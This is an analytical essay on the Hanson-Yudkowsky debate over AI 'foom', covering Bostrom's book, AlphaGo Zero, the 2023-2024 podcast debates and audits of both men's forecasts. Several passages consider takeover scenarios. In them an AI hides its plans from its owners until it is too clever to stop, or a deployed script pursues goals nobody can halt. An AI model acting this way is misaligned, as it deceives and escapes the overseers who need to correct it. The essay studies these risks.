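In 2014 Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a few dozen reviews of it. Only two of the reviews mentioned his main objection, and he said this made him look like the one with the problem. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting from minutes to years was more likely than a slower one, and that in that case one project would probably end up in charge. Hanson wanted to know how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at innovation than everyone else combined.

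He argued, in part, that better software helps people write still better software, but that if it helps everyone about equally, no project gains on the others. A project could keep its improvements to itself, but it would then earn nothing from selling them and have less money for the next improvement.

He also argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of good software modules. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everyone bows down. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions and thousands of people to run it, and Hanson expected the same of superintelligence.

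The feedback argument puts the burden of proof in the right place, since an AI that speeds up research for everyone gives nobody a lead. The argument is weaker if the most useful AI is one that a project keeps for its own research. A company might sell an older system to pay its bills while using its newest one to develop a successor. The blacksmith joke is a good one, but it is poor evidence because it assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence is spread across the economy the way industry is.

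Hanson ended by asking what he was missing, and one commenter answered that a new question can matter more than new tools. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a maternity ward by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed world trade by treating the box rather than the cargo as the thing to transport. An AI that was better at asking such questions might not need thousands of new modules. But other people could copy both ideas as soon as they saw them work, and containers spread through many competing firms. The examples support Yudkowsky's view that a single insight can have large effects, but they also support Hanson's view that the benefits spread beyond whoever has the insight first.

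In November Hanson added that the book had much thoughtful analysis of what a foom would mean and how to respond, but he complained that Bostrom had assumed readers already thought a foom was likely enough to be worth the effort. He had also drawn on his nine years in AI research, which had ended two decades earlier. In that time he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. He did not discuss neural networks, although they had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012.

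### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky started the next exchange in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned by playing itself, starting with only the rules. Before each move it searched through likely continuations, and training adjusted the network to bring its first guess closer to what the search had found. Better guesses then improved the next search. It was superhuman after three days and became the strongest version so far, running on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

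Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He recalled Hanson arguing that accumulated knowledge matters much more than architecture. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program used none of it and played better. He also recalled Hanson expecting AI to need components from many companies, so that no laboratory would get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that and came from one laboratory.

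Yudkowsky's third point was about speed. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers lost interest. The program did not redesign itself, so he concluded that progress can look like a foom even without self-improvement.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Hanson could still argue that the real world contains facts that would take even a very fast learner a long time to collect. Yudkowsky wanted this written down as a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought everyone would die if it were false. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

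Yudkowsky had first posted this on Facebook, where Hanson replied. When it appeared on LessWrong a few days later without those replies, Hanson wrote a new one. He wrote that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind and praised its developers. But most useful software, he argued, combines many simple tools in very complicated ways. If broad human-level AI needs a hundred tools and a lot of detail to connect them, we would learn little about how close it is from going from forty tools to forty-one.

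Hanson thought that broad, powerful systems such as the human brain would provide the best evidence about whether such systems have to be complicated, and that one simple, narrow program would be little evidence either way. He agreed that neither his view nor Yudkowsky's was easy to prove wrong.

Several readers thought he was giving the program too little weight. One argued that it was more than another tool, because a single learning method had replaced the complicated combination of parts that earlier programs needed. Another saw it as a third or fourth data point, since similar networks had already done well at recognising images and playing Atari games. Others distinguished the training method, which would work for many games, from the trained program, which could only play Go. Even the method needed a game with a fully visible state and a limited list of possible moves, and little of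 the world economy meets those conditions.

The result damaged Hanson's claim about content, because a fairly simple method had recreated and surpassed centuries of expert knowledge in days, at least where a computer can simulate the whole problem. It did much less damage to his claim about locality. Yudkowsky himself attributed DeepMind's lead to Google's special chips, skill at using existing ideas, or both. One idea he named was ResNets, a network design that Microsoft researchers had published two years earlier. The leading laboratory was therefore building on a competitor's work, much as Hanson would expect.

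One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move towards Yudkowsky if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated. This was more useful than most of the debate because he named a trend that anyone could watch.

### Lumpiness and agency in 2019

In 2019 Hanson asked whether AI services would improve in a few big lumps, which would favour a single supplier, or in many small steps. He was restating his earlier question about insights in a form that economists could study. He relied on research on innovation and citations, which makes small steps a reasonable starting point, but a record of mostly small advances can't rule out a rare large one.

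AI Impacts' summary of its interview with him that year also records his view that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. By then this was hard to defend from the outside alone, since the same family of methods had already worked on images, Atari games and Go. The summary adds that people lack a good sense of how much research human-level AI still needs. This is hard to reconcile with his case for waiting, which relied on experienced researchers to judge how much remained.

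In his other post that year, Hanson criticized Christiano's account of gradual failure. Christiano replied that Hanson had misread him, and neither changed his position.

### *Foom Update*

By May 2022 language models could write passable essays and computer code, and some people were urging Hanson to reconsider. In a post called *Foom Update*, he accepted that the new systems did well on an impressively wide range of tasks, using fairly simple architectures, huge numbers of parameters and very large datasets. But they did almost no self-improvement. Their goals were also simple and separate from the rest of the system, so he saw little sign of the sudden change in values that the foom story requires.

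He considered all this weak evidence because he thought human-level AI was still a long way off. He conceded that architecture seemed to matter a lot, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which was slight evidence against a single winner.

Hanson was right that these models looked nothing like a machine rewriting itself in a basement. But they went a long way towards meeting the 2017 reader's second test, because the same simple kind of network had become much more capable as it grew. His post dealt with the argument about self-improvement better than the one about complexity. A month later he published his longer case for waiting, and Kokotajlo answered it.

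### How the argument changed

Hanson and Yudkowsky kept returning to whether one team could find something powerful enough to outgrow everyone else. They talked about architecture in 2008, insights in 2011 and simple tools in 2017, and Hanson wrote about modules in 2014 and lumps in 2019, but the question was much the same. It has two parts: how much one discovery can add to a machine's abilities, and how long its discoverers can keep it from their rivals. They spent far more time on the first part. AlphaGo Zero and the language models shifted the evidence on that part towards Yudkowsky's view, while the small gaps between leading systems in 2022 favoured Hanson's view on the second.

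Yudkowsky changed his mind more than Hanson did, though not because of Hanson. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had shifted his views. Yudkowsky didn't remember them shifting his views at all, but said that events like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, had shifted them a lot. In his replies from these years, Hanson fit each new system into the view he already held.

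People kept answering Hanson, but the exchanges became much shorter. Yudkowsky wrote 25 chapters' worth of posts in their 2008 debate, but only one post in 2017. That post, on AlphaGo Zero, was listed with 17 comments on GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, while Hanson's reply drew 44 on LessWrong. Prominent researchers also answered him occasionally, including Christiano in 2019 and Kokotajlo in 2022.

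## The podcast debates of 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to ask him about AI safety and then connect it to crypto, but in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he told them that AI would kill everyone, perhaps within two years and perhaps within twenty. Adams later said on Bankless that he had an "existential crisis" halfway through and that the rest of his agenda seemed meaningless. He and Hoffman wanted another interpretation, so they invited Hanson.

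Richard Hanania, a political commentator, had the same idea and reached Hanson first. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania explains that he had only just discovered the 2008 debate, and that his habit of trusting clever, arrogant prophets of doom now conflicted with his habit of trusting Hanson. He tried to get both Hanson and Yudkowsky on his podcast, but Yudkowsky did not reply.

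Hanson had not heard Yudkowsky's interview before either conversation. He knew Yudkowsky's views from years of arguing with him, and mostly responded to the foom scenario of 2008. One reader of Hanania's transcript complained that Hanson had "heavily strawmanned" Yudkowsky. The reader argued that an AI need not improve itself in secret to become dangerous, because developers might keep making their systems more capable until one was.

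The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky had been describing progress driven by developers since at least 2021. But it affects only part of Hanson's answer. If developers everywhere are making their systems more capable, somebody still has to explain why one system would end up far ahead of the others, or why they would all turn on people together.

### Hanania and the "betterness explosion"

In the interview, which CSPI released on 13 March 2023 as *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanania read aloud a parody that Hanson wrote in 2011. In it, somebody discovers the basics of a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better at the theory itself. After a few rounds of this he can conquer the world, so everyone had better hope he is nice.

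Hanson said that some abstract words name things people can adjust, while others only summarise what people want. Nobody looks for a single setting that makes the world nicer, for example. As in his response to Bostrom, he suspected that "intelligence" is often just a name for general ability. Walmart is far more capable than any individual, but it cannot make itself richer just by deciding to.

Hanson himself, though, named some features that might make a single brain smarter, such as a larger size or cells that fire faster. Engineers can give a machine more processors or faster ones, so the comparison with betterness fails there. The argument then depends on how much the extra speed and size would help.

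Hanson thought faster researchers would achieve less than people expect. He argued that since doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily double economic growth, doubling their speed would not either. That doesn't quite follow, because faster researchers are not the same as more researchers, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. Hanson's better argument was that innovation also requires trying things in the world, which is slow however fast anyone thinks.

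Hanson took another argument from Douglas Lenat, the AI researcher behind Eurisko and Cyc, who thought most useful knowledge is specific. The manager of a coal plant, for example, uses some general knowledge, such as the physics of heat, but mostly needs to know about that plant, its pipes and its staff. Hanania offered the germ theory of disease as a counterexample, since one general idea changed all of medicine. Hanson answered that general ideas need many specific ones before they are useful. The ancient Greeks knew that steam could push things, but they could not have built an industrial economy without the metals and the other parts.

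Hanania also asked why tiny machines appear in so many doom scenarios. Hanson explained that a takeover within a week can include only fast steps. Clearing ground for a tank factory takes years, while a factory that arranges individual atoms might fit in a shoebox and copy itself quickly. But someone has to build the first one, and no one had in the nearly forty years since the engineer Eric Drexler described the idea. An AI could skip that wait only if clever calculation can replace laboratory work.

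Hanania suggested that the AI might wait for humans to do the research and then steal it. Hanson replied that by then everyone would have the same technology, and that the AI's owners would have been testing it for decades. He asked where the code would be if a program that schedules taxis also had a plan to conquer the world. That question suits a program that people write line by line, but a neural network's abilities are spread over billions of numbers that its makers cannot simply read, so they might well miss such a plan.

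Hanson did not treat every worry about AI as foolish. When Hanania asked why nobody could just instruct an AI not to make humanity regret creating it, Hanson explained the difficulty on Yudkowsky's behalf. An employer can correct a new housekeeper who misunderstands her, but if the AI becomes too powerful too quickly, its makers have to get every instruction right the first time. (Dead people, as Hanania realised, have no regrets.)

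Hanson put the chance that Yudkowsky was completely right at "less than 1%". Hanania asked whether it was also below 0.1%, because the difference matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. Hanson did not give a second number, but said he was even more confident that it was too early to work on the problem. He said ChatGPT was "just not close" to human. He had left graduate school for Silicon Valley in the early 1980s because he had read in newspapers that AI was about to take over everything, and he thought people were making the same mistake again.

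### Bankless

Bankless released Hanson's conversation with Adams and Hoffman, *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), on 15 April. He described himself as "conventional on methods and weird on topics" and went through the assumptions he thought a foom requires, much as he did in his proposal for foom liability. He added that one discovery would have to keep producing gains until the AI had improved perhaps ten-billion-fold, when most discoveries soon stop yielding anything new, and that the AI's owners would have to miss what was happening early on, before it was clever enough to hide it.

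But owners who noticed a sudden improvement might be delighted, because a company that has spent heavily on an AI wants it to get better. They could easily read the early stages of a foom as commercial success. Hanson allowed for owners who interpret the changes too optimistically, but he counted this as one more unlikely assumption.

He also complained that people who write these scenarios often assume that AIs have no conflicts with each other or within themselves. Human societies put enormous effort into keeping the peace, and he saw no reason why AIs would have peace without similar effort. The complaint applies to many stories about AI, though not to Kokotajlo, who had given Hanson reasons for expecting AIs to cooperate. The hosts concluded that a civil war involving many AIs was more likely than conquest by one, that people might end up as the AIs' pets, and that Hanson worried more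 about regulation of AI than about AI itself. But a war among AIs far more powerful than people might not be safe for the people living nearby.

The blog post *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023) said the hosts knew about crypto but not AI, so Yudkowsky had "blindsided" them, whereas Hanson "patiently pours water" on Yudkowsky's story. Roughly the last half hour covered crypto and Hanson's theory about alien civilisations. Hoffman thought the episode became really interesting in its second half.

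### The debate with Shapira

Liron Shapira had prepared much more for his debate with Hanson. He had recommended another interview with Hanson, The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* (2023), though he completely disagreed with its conclusion. In the notes to a later debate, *Richard Hanania vs Liron Shapira*, Shapira says his podcast Doom Debates exists to raise awareness of "imminent extinction" from AI. He also belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer organisation.

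Hanson's debate with Liron Shapira appeared on 8 July 2024 and lasted just over two hours. In *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2024) called Hanson a legend among rationalists and one of his biggest intellectual influences. Shapira wanted to make the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate because he thought Yudkowsky had given up arguing with Hanson. Doom Debates' *Preparing for my AI Doom Debate with Robin Hanson* (2024), released three days earlier, shows Shapira going through Hanson's past debates and writings and choosing which disagreements to press.

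Shapira put P(doom) at about 50% and Hanson put it at less than 1%, though Hanson's figure again referred to a foom and its consequences. Agreeing on definitions would not have closed that gap, and the two also disagreed about what to measure.

Hanson judged AI progress by the share of jobs AI could do more cheaply than people. Extending that trend, he thought human-level AI might take a century, and that it was "not at all crazy" to expect people to still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira judged progress by what he called optimization power, the ability to choose actions that bring about a particular outcome. A chess program has a lot of this ability, but only in chess. He expected machines that could plan in the real world as well as chess programs plan a game, very plausibly within three to ten years, and within thirty at most.

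Self-driving taxis were a big advance by Shapira's measure but almost no progress by Hanson's. Shapira said that Waymo's cars already drove around the San Francisco Bay Area far more safely than people, although they had displaced few drivers. Hanson's measure is harder to inflate with an impressive demonstration, but it lags behind what machines can do because firms need time to adopt them and regulators need time to allow their use.

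### Innovation, culture and brains

Hanson preferred to talk about innovation, which he divided into inventing things and spreading them. He thought spreading usually matters more. In Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), Shapira tried to use this view against him, arguing that an idea can travel from one part of a giant AI to another in under a millisecond. If slow spreading is the main limit on growth, then removing the delay should produce an explosion.

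This is a clever argument on Hanson's own terms, and it works for ideas the AI can use internally, such as a better way to write software. It works less well for a new battery, because other people still have to build the factories, learn to run them and persuade customers to buy the batteries. Hanson includes all of that in what he calls spreading.

Hanson and Shapira had a similar disagreement about why humans outdid other apes. Hanson again credited culture. Shapira revived Yudkowsky's question about raising an ape to be a scientist, but imagined the ape growing up in a virtual-reality headset, surrounded by a highly enlightened ape culture. Hanson said this would not work, because apes cannot watch others, work out which parts of their behaviour matter, and copy those parts. Shapira objected afterwards that an ape who copied physicists perfectly would still not invent the theory of relativity.

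Hanson had also said that big brains probably paid off through "more clever analysis" of complicated social situations. Shapira asked why the same cleverness would not explain better tools too. It is a good question, and the two seem to have been closer than they sounded, since working out which behaviour is worth copying already takes a good deal of understanding. Even if individual brains deserve more of the credit, it doesn't follow that one artificial brain could outdo the whole world.

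### Tigers and the growth record

Hanson expected the next change to cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to perhaps two months, with the acceleration visible over roughly five years. He still thought the safest prediction was that the whole world would speed up together.

Shapira later pointed out that "the whole world" here means the human economy. Apes did not share in its faster growth, and horses stopped sharing in it once people no longer needed them for transport. Hanson's trend therefore cannot show that humans will share in the growth the next time it speeds up. Unlike horses, people own property, but that helps them only while the AIs respect it.

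During the debate Shapira asked what Hanson's method would have predicted a million years ago. Hanson said an observer could have noticed early humans sharing innovations faster than other animals, and might have forecast a long acceleration. He admitted the sudden steps would have been harder to foresee. An observer who tracked only mammals as a group might also have missed humans. Hanson accepted that this left a lot of uncertainty, but asked how uncertainty became "a 50% chance of us all dying in the next generation".

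Shapira answered with an argument about reaction time, which he developed in his analysis. He imagined tigers that notice the Industrial Revolution in the late 1700s and have a few decades to respond, but adapt through genetic changes that take hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson had replied to an earlier version of this comparison that other species, unlike people, had no way to monitor threats or coordinate against them.

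People can react faster than tigers, but they may still be too slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 5% of the economy's work and its share doubles every year. It would reach 80% in four years. A government that waited two years to confirm the trend would have two years left to act, and AI would by then be doing a fifth of the work.

### Seven conditions

Hanson defended his low figure by listing seven conditions that must hold for a foom to end in disaster. Most had already appeared in his liability proposal, and the last was that no other AI notices and opposes the one taking power.

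Shapira calculated that seven independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, would all be true less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ is about 0.8%). But he called this a known trick, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He said he could equally list everything that has to go right for people to survive. Hanson answered that Shapira would then need to name some underlying event that makes the conditions happen together.

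Shapira proposed that superintelligence itself links the conditions. If a system has improved enormously and its goals differ from its makers', they have probably already failed to monitor it. For example, if three of the conditions have a 50% chance each, and the other four are each 90% likely once those three are met, the chance of all seven is about 8%. That is about ten times the chance if each of the seven were an independent 50% risk. To reach 50% by this route alone, every condition would have to be about 91% likely given the ones before it. Shapira was right that the conditions are linked, but he would still need a strong argument for nearly every one to reach his own 50% estimate.

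### Firms, rivals and the law

Hanson repeated his comparison with corporations, this time citing advertisements, which firms are much better at designing than customers are at resisting. Shapira replied that corporations are only mildly superintelligent because they still depend on human staff, whereas he meant a mind that could copy itself a billion times, with each copy better than the best human at everything.

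He imagined a future chatbot, "GPT-10", that gives a business owner a script for making more money. The owner runs it, and the script starts pursuing plans nobody intended, and nobody can stop it. Hanson asked why this was worse than bad advice from a consultant, since billions of other people would have their own AIs to protect them. One listener was not reassured, and pointed out that tens of millions of people cooperate as a country, so AIs might cooperate too.

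Hanson and Shapira also argued about whether the AIs' laws would protect people. Since his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson has compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. He thinks a retiree should care more about whether the locals obey the law than about whether they share her values. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson accepted that laws can change suddenly, and said that someone moving for good would have to judge how long the rule of law would last.

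Shapira thought this missed his point, because Poland stood for the entire world and people would have nowhere else to go. Hanson's more useful answer was that people should avoid creating separate legal, financial and political systems for AIs. If people and AIs depend on the same courts and banks, the AIs would have more to lose by destroying them. This could help early on, but would matter less if AIs came to run those institutions without people.

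Shapira noted that AI companies admit that training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers will not be enough for a superintelligence. Hanson dismissed the admission as good public relations, because no firm wants to look complacent about risk. That may be why companies say it, but people cannot reliably rate a machine's work if they do not understand it. Shapira did not press him on this.

### What would change Hanson's mind

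Shapira asked what warning would make Hanson worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said he would look for a substantial rise in the rate at which machines take over job tasks. He would expect revenue to rise with it, both for the companies that sell the automation and for those that supply their infrastructure. If that happened, he would check how fast the change was accelerating and in which areas, and watch those areas more closely.

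He gave no figure for how large a rise would count, so people could disagree about whether the same statistics met his condition. He also did not promise to support a pause or much early research if it was met. He thought that even then people would mostly have to wait for particular systems to misbehave, and test them more as they became more capable. He was open to arguments that he should track something else. In the Hanania interview he had said that for anyone who did expect a foom, more research on control would be cheap compared with slowing AI down.

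Shapira told a listener that he would lower his own estimate if human-level AI turned out to be fifty or more years away, or if governments treated the danger as an emergency and agreed to pause. He would also lower it if alignment proved easier than he thought, though he considered that unlikely.

### An interview more than a debate

Listeners told Shapira that the conversation had seemed more like an interview than a debate, and he largely agreed. He said that most guests hold a few simple beliefs about AI, while Hanson had a study or a related theory to support each answer, so Shapira spent much of the time finding out what Hanson thought. Hanson said at the end that he was still unclear about the scenario Shapira feared, and suggested that Shapira write it down in a short essay. Shapira considered it the obvious default view that people were close to building superintelligence and far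 from knowing how to control it.

Shapira estimated that his arguments in the debate were about 60% as good as he could have made with unlimited time. He later spent five hours reviewing the recording and responded to highlights making up about 30% of it. People who know the debate only from those highlights have therefore seen Hanson's spontaneous remarks alongside replies that Shapira had time to prepare.

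When he announced the debate, Shapira wrote that it had brought out some of their cruxes, "though by no means all". (A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it changed.) His analysis focused on two cruxes, whether a single mind could become vastly better than humans at achieving goals and whether economic data would give enough warning.

Hanson and Shapira made much less progress on a third point. Shapira said that doom could follow a takeoff of any speed, even one that lasted decades. Hanson kept answering that many AIs would hold each other back. Shapira needed to explain why they would not, as Kokotajlo had tried to do two years earlier, but he mostly returned to how powerful each AI would be.

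A specialist might have noticed this sooner, but Hanania and the Bankless hosts were new to the subject, and Shapira was a well-read campaigner, not a researcher. In *Rationalist podcasts unite*, Shapira counted 30,000 hours of viewing for his show and discussed why his guests, with one exception, never change their minds.

David Duvenaud was much closer to the research. Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard spoke with him in May 2023 on their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting. According to Forethought's *Politics and power post automation*, Duvenaud is an associate professor at the University of Toronto who has spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how people could lose control of their economies and governments without any one AI seizing power. Hanson would find it much harder to answer that case by arguing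 that a foom is unlikely.

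## How the forecasts have fared

Hanson, Yudkowsky and their critics argued mostly about events that have not happened yet. But the 2008 debate also included many smaller claims about how AI would develop in the meantime, and Hanson later added a timeline, a statistical study and several bets. By late 2026, enough has happened to check many of these.

### An audit of the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, sided with Yudkowsky on AI coming before brain emulations. Selecting predictions from scattered sources can make anyone look wise or foolish, so the reviewer used only the e-book of the debate and compared the two men with each other. The reviewer considered only claims on which strong evidence had since come in, and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the fifteen years after the debate.

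This is a reasonable test for two people who rarely gave numbers, but it requires someone to judge what each man's view implied. The reviewer also skimmed parts of the book and thought the most likely mistake was missing an important statement.

Yudkowsky's clearest win was on Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense facts. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought there was hardly any knowledge to import, and suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before. Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic, because a stored link between "Bob" and "engineer" means something only to a person who can read the words. By 2023 Cyc's makers claimed 25 million entries and still had customers, but the leading AI systems did not use it.

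The reviewer gave Hanson three clear wins, the first on whether AIs could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs of the same design would form their own concepts of an apple, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected sharing to become easier as designs converged. By 2023 most leading systems used one kind of neural network, the transformer. Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images without great difficulty and merge two versions of the same image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

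Second, Hanson was right that one project's improvements would help other projects. A better transformer, for example, would help with speech, images and text, no matter which project found it. Yudkowsky had expected improvements to stay within the project that made them.

The third was on computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson wrote much less on the subject but put more weight on hardware. The reviewer dates the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and thinks its most important feature was that it ran on graphics processors, which allowed a much bigger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, for a total increase of about 65,000-fold.

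Other claims were harder to score, such as whether AI needs the knowledge that people have built up. AlphaGo Zero was evidence for Yudkowsky's side, since it learned Go without any human games. But DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits more people for the data (18) than for the architecture. The reviewer leaned slightly towards Hanson, assuming that language models matter more for general intelligence than Go programs do, but thought neither man had been clear enough to claim a win.

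Whether AI has advanced through a few big insights or many small ones is also open to interpretation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, which seems closer to Hanson's view, but the underlying design is simple, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that simple designs would work across many subjects. The reviewer searched the e-book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

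The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. That seems fair, though two of his three wins are nearly the same prediction. Those two matter to the dispute over takeoff because a leader whose methods spread quickly will find it harder to leave everyone behind. Yudkowsky's wins, on Cyc and brain emulation, have little bearing on whether a leader can do that.

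The reviewer also concluded that Hanson's rule about relying on tested ideas had held up well. The rule worked for his predictions from economics, about designs converging and improvements spreading. But his faith in Cyc came from a lesson that one experienced AI researcher had drawn from his own work, and the rule didn't keep Hanson from making that mistake.

### What readers would change

Several readers of the audit thought Yudkowsky should have won the point about sharing knowledge. They noted that companies mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse very little of the old one. One of them thought this would be very surprising if Hanson were right.

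For example, suppose one company trains a model on a library with no books about malaria, and another trains a model on a library with no books about Napoleon. Nobody can simply join the two networks into one that covers both subjects. Averaging their weights works only if both models began as copies of the same partly trained network, which rival companies' models do not.

Other readers pointed out that a slower way already existed. A developer can have a strong model write thousands of worked examples and then train a weaker model on them, as hobbyists were doing with GPT-4 in 2023.

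Yudkowsky was therefore mostly right about the internals of these systems, while Hanson was right that useful methods and abilities would spread. The spread of abilities matters more for takeoff, because a rival can catch up by copying a system's abilities without its internals. But this kind of copying requires access to the leader's model, so a company that kept its best system for its own use would give its rivals no answers to learn from.

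The most damaging objection to Hanson's view concerns deep learning. One reader recalled his view as implying that deep learning could not possibly work, because intelligence would need a great deal of separate engineering for each skill. The audit does not score him on this, and he never said it so flatly in 2008. But his 2019 interview with AI Impacts supports the reader's recollection. He argued there that most of the value in any set of tools lies in the many specific ones, and that the same should be true of intelligence. He thought people who expect a few powerful principles were generalising from academic subjects such as mathematics, when they should look at living things and industry. He also doubted that researchers could yet reproduce all the small, messy things that insects do.

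Hanson has said he might change his mind if he saw examples of a single large innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. Deep learning now looks like a good candidate, because this one family of methods has taken over translation, programming, image recognition and many other fields that each used to have their own specialists and techniques.

In Hanson's defence, a large trained network may contain thousands of specific skills, which would make the resulting mind mostly content even though the training method is general. This fits his view that a capable mind has to know a great deal, but not his expectation that people would have to supply the knowledge piece by piece, which was why he was interested in Cyc.

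Readers also disputed the point about computing power. One argued that if a time traveller had taken today's research papers back to 2008, people could have got a long way with the computers they had, and that nobody needed more hardware until there were methods that could use it. Another noted that a trained model can run on a laptop, so running a model takes little computing power even though training it takes a lot. The reviewer replied that the laptop models were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning. Yudkowsky gave his readers little reason to expect the enormous machines that developers turned out to need, which are much harder to build in secret, though he may still be right about what is possible in principle.

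A later reviewer of the audit drew a different lesson. Astrologers, the reviewer wrote, are skilled at writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. If people still disagree about how a prediction turned out after its date has passed, it may have been astrology from the start. Hanson's later forecasts are better in this respect because several of them have numbers and dates.

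### "At least a century"

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had reached that estimate in 2012 by asking researchers how far their own fields had come.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) describes returning to a conference on probability in AI, a subject he had worked on two decades before. He guessed that his old field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there with as much experience roughly agreed. At those rates, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years.

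He went on asking experts he met at conferences and private events, and added their answers to the post until 2017. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out the areas where progress had turned out well. These are some of the answers:

| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
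| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Reasoning with constraints | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large datasets | 5% | Faster in the last two or three years |
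| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

Hanson knew that researchers gave much earlier dates, often forty or fifty years away, when asked directly when human-level AI would arrive. He thought those answers less reliable because people think about distant things in simple, abstract terms and forget the obstacles. They may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day but much less sure about next week with the person they are seeing now. A researcher who has struggled with one problem for twenty years, by contrast, remembers everything that didn't work. Hanson also pointed out that researchers gave dates perhaps twice as far away when asked when machines would take most people's jobs, though that should happen at about the same time as human-level AI.

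Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, considered other explanations for the mismatch. Hanson had so few answers that he might have happened to pick slow fields, or researchers who are hard to impress. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about fifteen experts and adds that the average field may be the wrong thing to measure. A few fields could reach human level long before the rest and be enough for what people would call general AI, and some of the fields that matter might not exist yet.

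The biggest weakness was the assumption of a steady pace. If a field had covered 5% of the distance by 2012, at a quarter of a percentage point a year, and its pace then began to double every five years, it would cover the other 95% in about 29 years instead of 380. A modest acceleration matters far more than whether the field had covered 5% or 10% by 2012.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that only one of the researchers had seen any acceleration. That was true of the early answers, but the last three people in Hanson's list who commented on the pace, in 2015 and 2016, all said that it had recently picked up. Hanson recorded their answers and was still giving "at least a century" in 2019. He did tell his interviewers that past experience would stop being relevant if the kinds of tools and problems changed, as they had already begun to with deep learning.

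The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges thought 27% of its sentences were true and 8% described something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem is, and for 2012 it was. Ordinary chatbots can now describe a video in paragraphs that are mostly accurate. Cardie's 20% estimate implied that human-level language was about eighty years away, but within ten years language models were writing passable essays.

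Full human-level AI, able to do every job more cheaply than a person, does not exist in 2026, so Hanson's forecast that it would take a century has not strictly failed. But the trend he based it on no longer holds in the fields that matter most to AI's recent progress. Progress in robotic grasping may still be closer to what he expected.

### Jobs and automation

Hanson preferred to judge AI by the work it takes over, and in 2019 he applied that test himself. In *Automation*, he recalls a debate that October among twelve Democratic presidential candidates. A moderator cited a study's estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation within ten years, and six of the candidates discussed automation. Hanson reasoned that revolutions usually grow out of earlier trends, so one that large should already show up in jobs data.

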